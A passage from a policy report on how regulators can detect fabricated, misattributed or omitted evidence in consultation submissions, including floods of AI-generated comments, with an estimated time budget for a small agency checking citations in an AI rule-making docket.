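Officials are more likely to catch fabricated or misattributed evidence if they check where it came from. They can contact the supposed authors, ask for the data and check whether the paper appeared shortly before the consultation closed. This takes hours per paper, so it is realistic only for the few studies that could change a decision. Deceivers also have much less to gain if a regulator won't base a requirement on a single study with secret data.

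A company can also mislead a regulator by leaving out unfavourable studies, even if every reference it submits is accurate. EU law requires pesticide companies to include recent published research on their products' side effects in their applications. The campaign group PAN Europe examined nine applications and identified about 434 studies that had found serious harm. The companies had found only 99 of them and considered none reliable. PAN Europe opposes pesticides and chose the studies itself, so the companies might dispute its count.

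Some rules address omissions. The FDA makes petitioners certify that they have included representative information unfavourable to their case. A draft of EFSA's *Submission of scientific peer-reviewed open literature* asked pesticide companies to list the studies they had read in full and excluded, with reasons. EU food law goes further by requiring companies to notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application. A company then can't quietly drop a study with a bad result, and an invented study would have no matching entry unless the company had planned the deception early. AI regulators could use a similar register for companies' safety tests, though they would probably need a new law to make it compulsory.

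A deceiver might also try to submit more material than officials can check. Skerry reports that Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments opposing it. If 20,000 comments each cited two real but obscure reports, one official would need about four years to look them all up. Officials who start from the decision can ignore most of these references because the rule doesn't depend on them.

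### What a small agency could do

Most dockets are smaller than the one in the example. The 40 AI dockets that Tran and colleagues studied contained about 26,500 citations, an average of about 660 each. About 130 of these would be research articles, which software can screen reasonably well. The other 530 would mostly be websites and government documents. The table gives a possible budget for a docket of this size and a decision that relies on 30 sources. The times are assumptions, and an agency should replace them with its own times after the first attempt.

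| Task | Assumed time | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check the 30 sources behind the decision for existence, support and retraction | 40 minutes each | 20 |
| Review about six flags among the research articles | 10 minutes each | 1 |
| Open a random 100 of the other 530 sources | 5 minutes each | 8 |
| Write to submitters about ten missing sources | 15 minutes each | 2.5 |
| Repeat the retraction lookup and publish the results | Once | 2 |

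The total is about 34 hours, slightly less than a working week. If five of the 530 references were false, the sample of 100 would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. One of the less accurate tools might flag 50 research articles instead of six, which would add about seven hours.

Comments on AI rules often cite the same well-known papers, so officials should check each paper's existence only once and keep a list of the results. Agencies could save more time by maintaining this list together. They would still need to check separately whether a paper supports each claim it is cited for.

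If the agency can't spare a week, it should keep the first task and drop the screening. If it has only a day, one official can open all 30 sources in about five hours, at ten minutes each, and spend the rest of the day reading the passages cited to support the requirements that would cost people the most.
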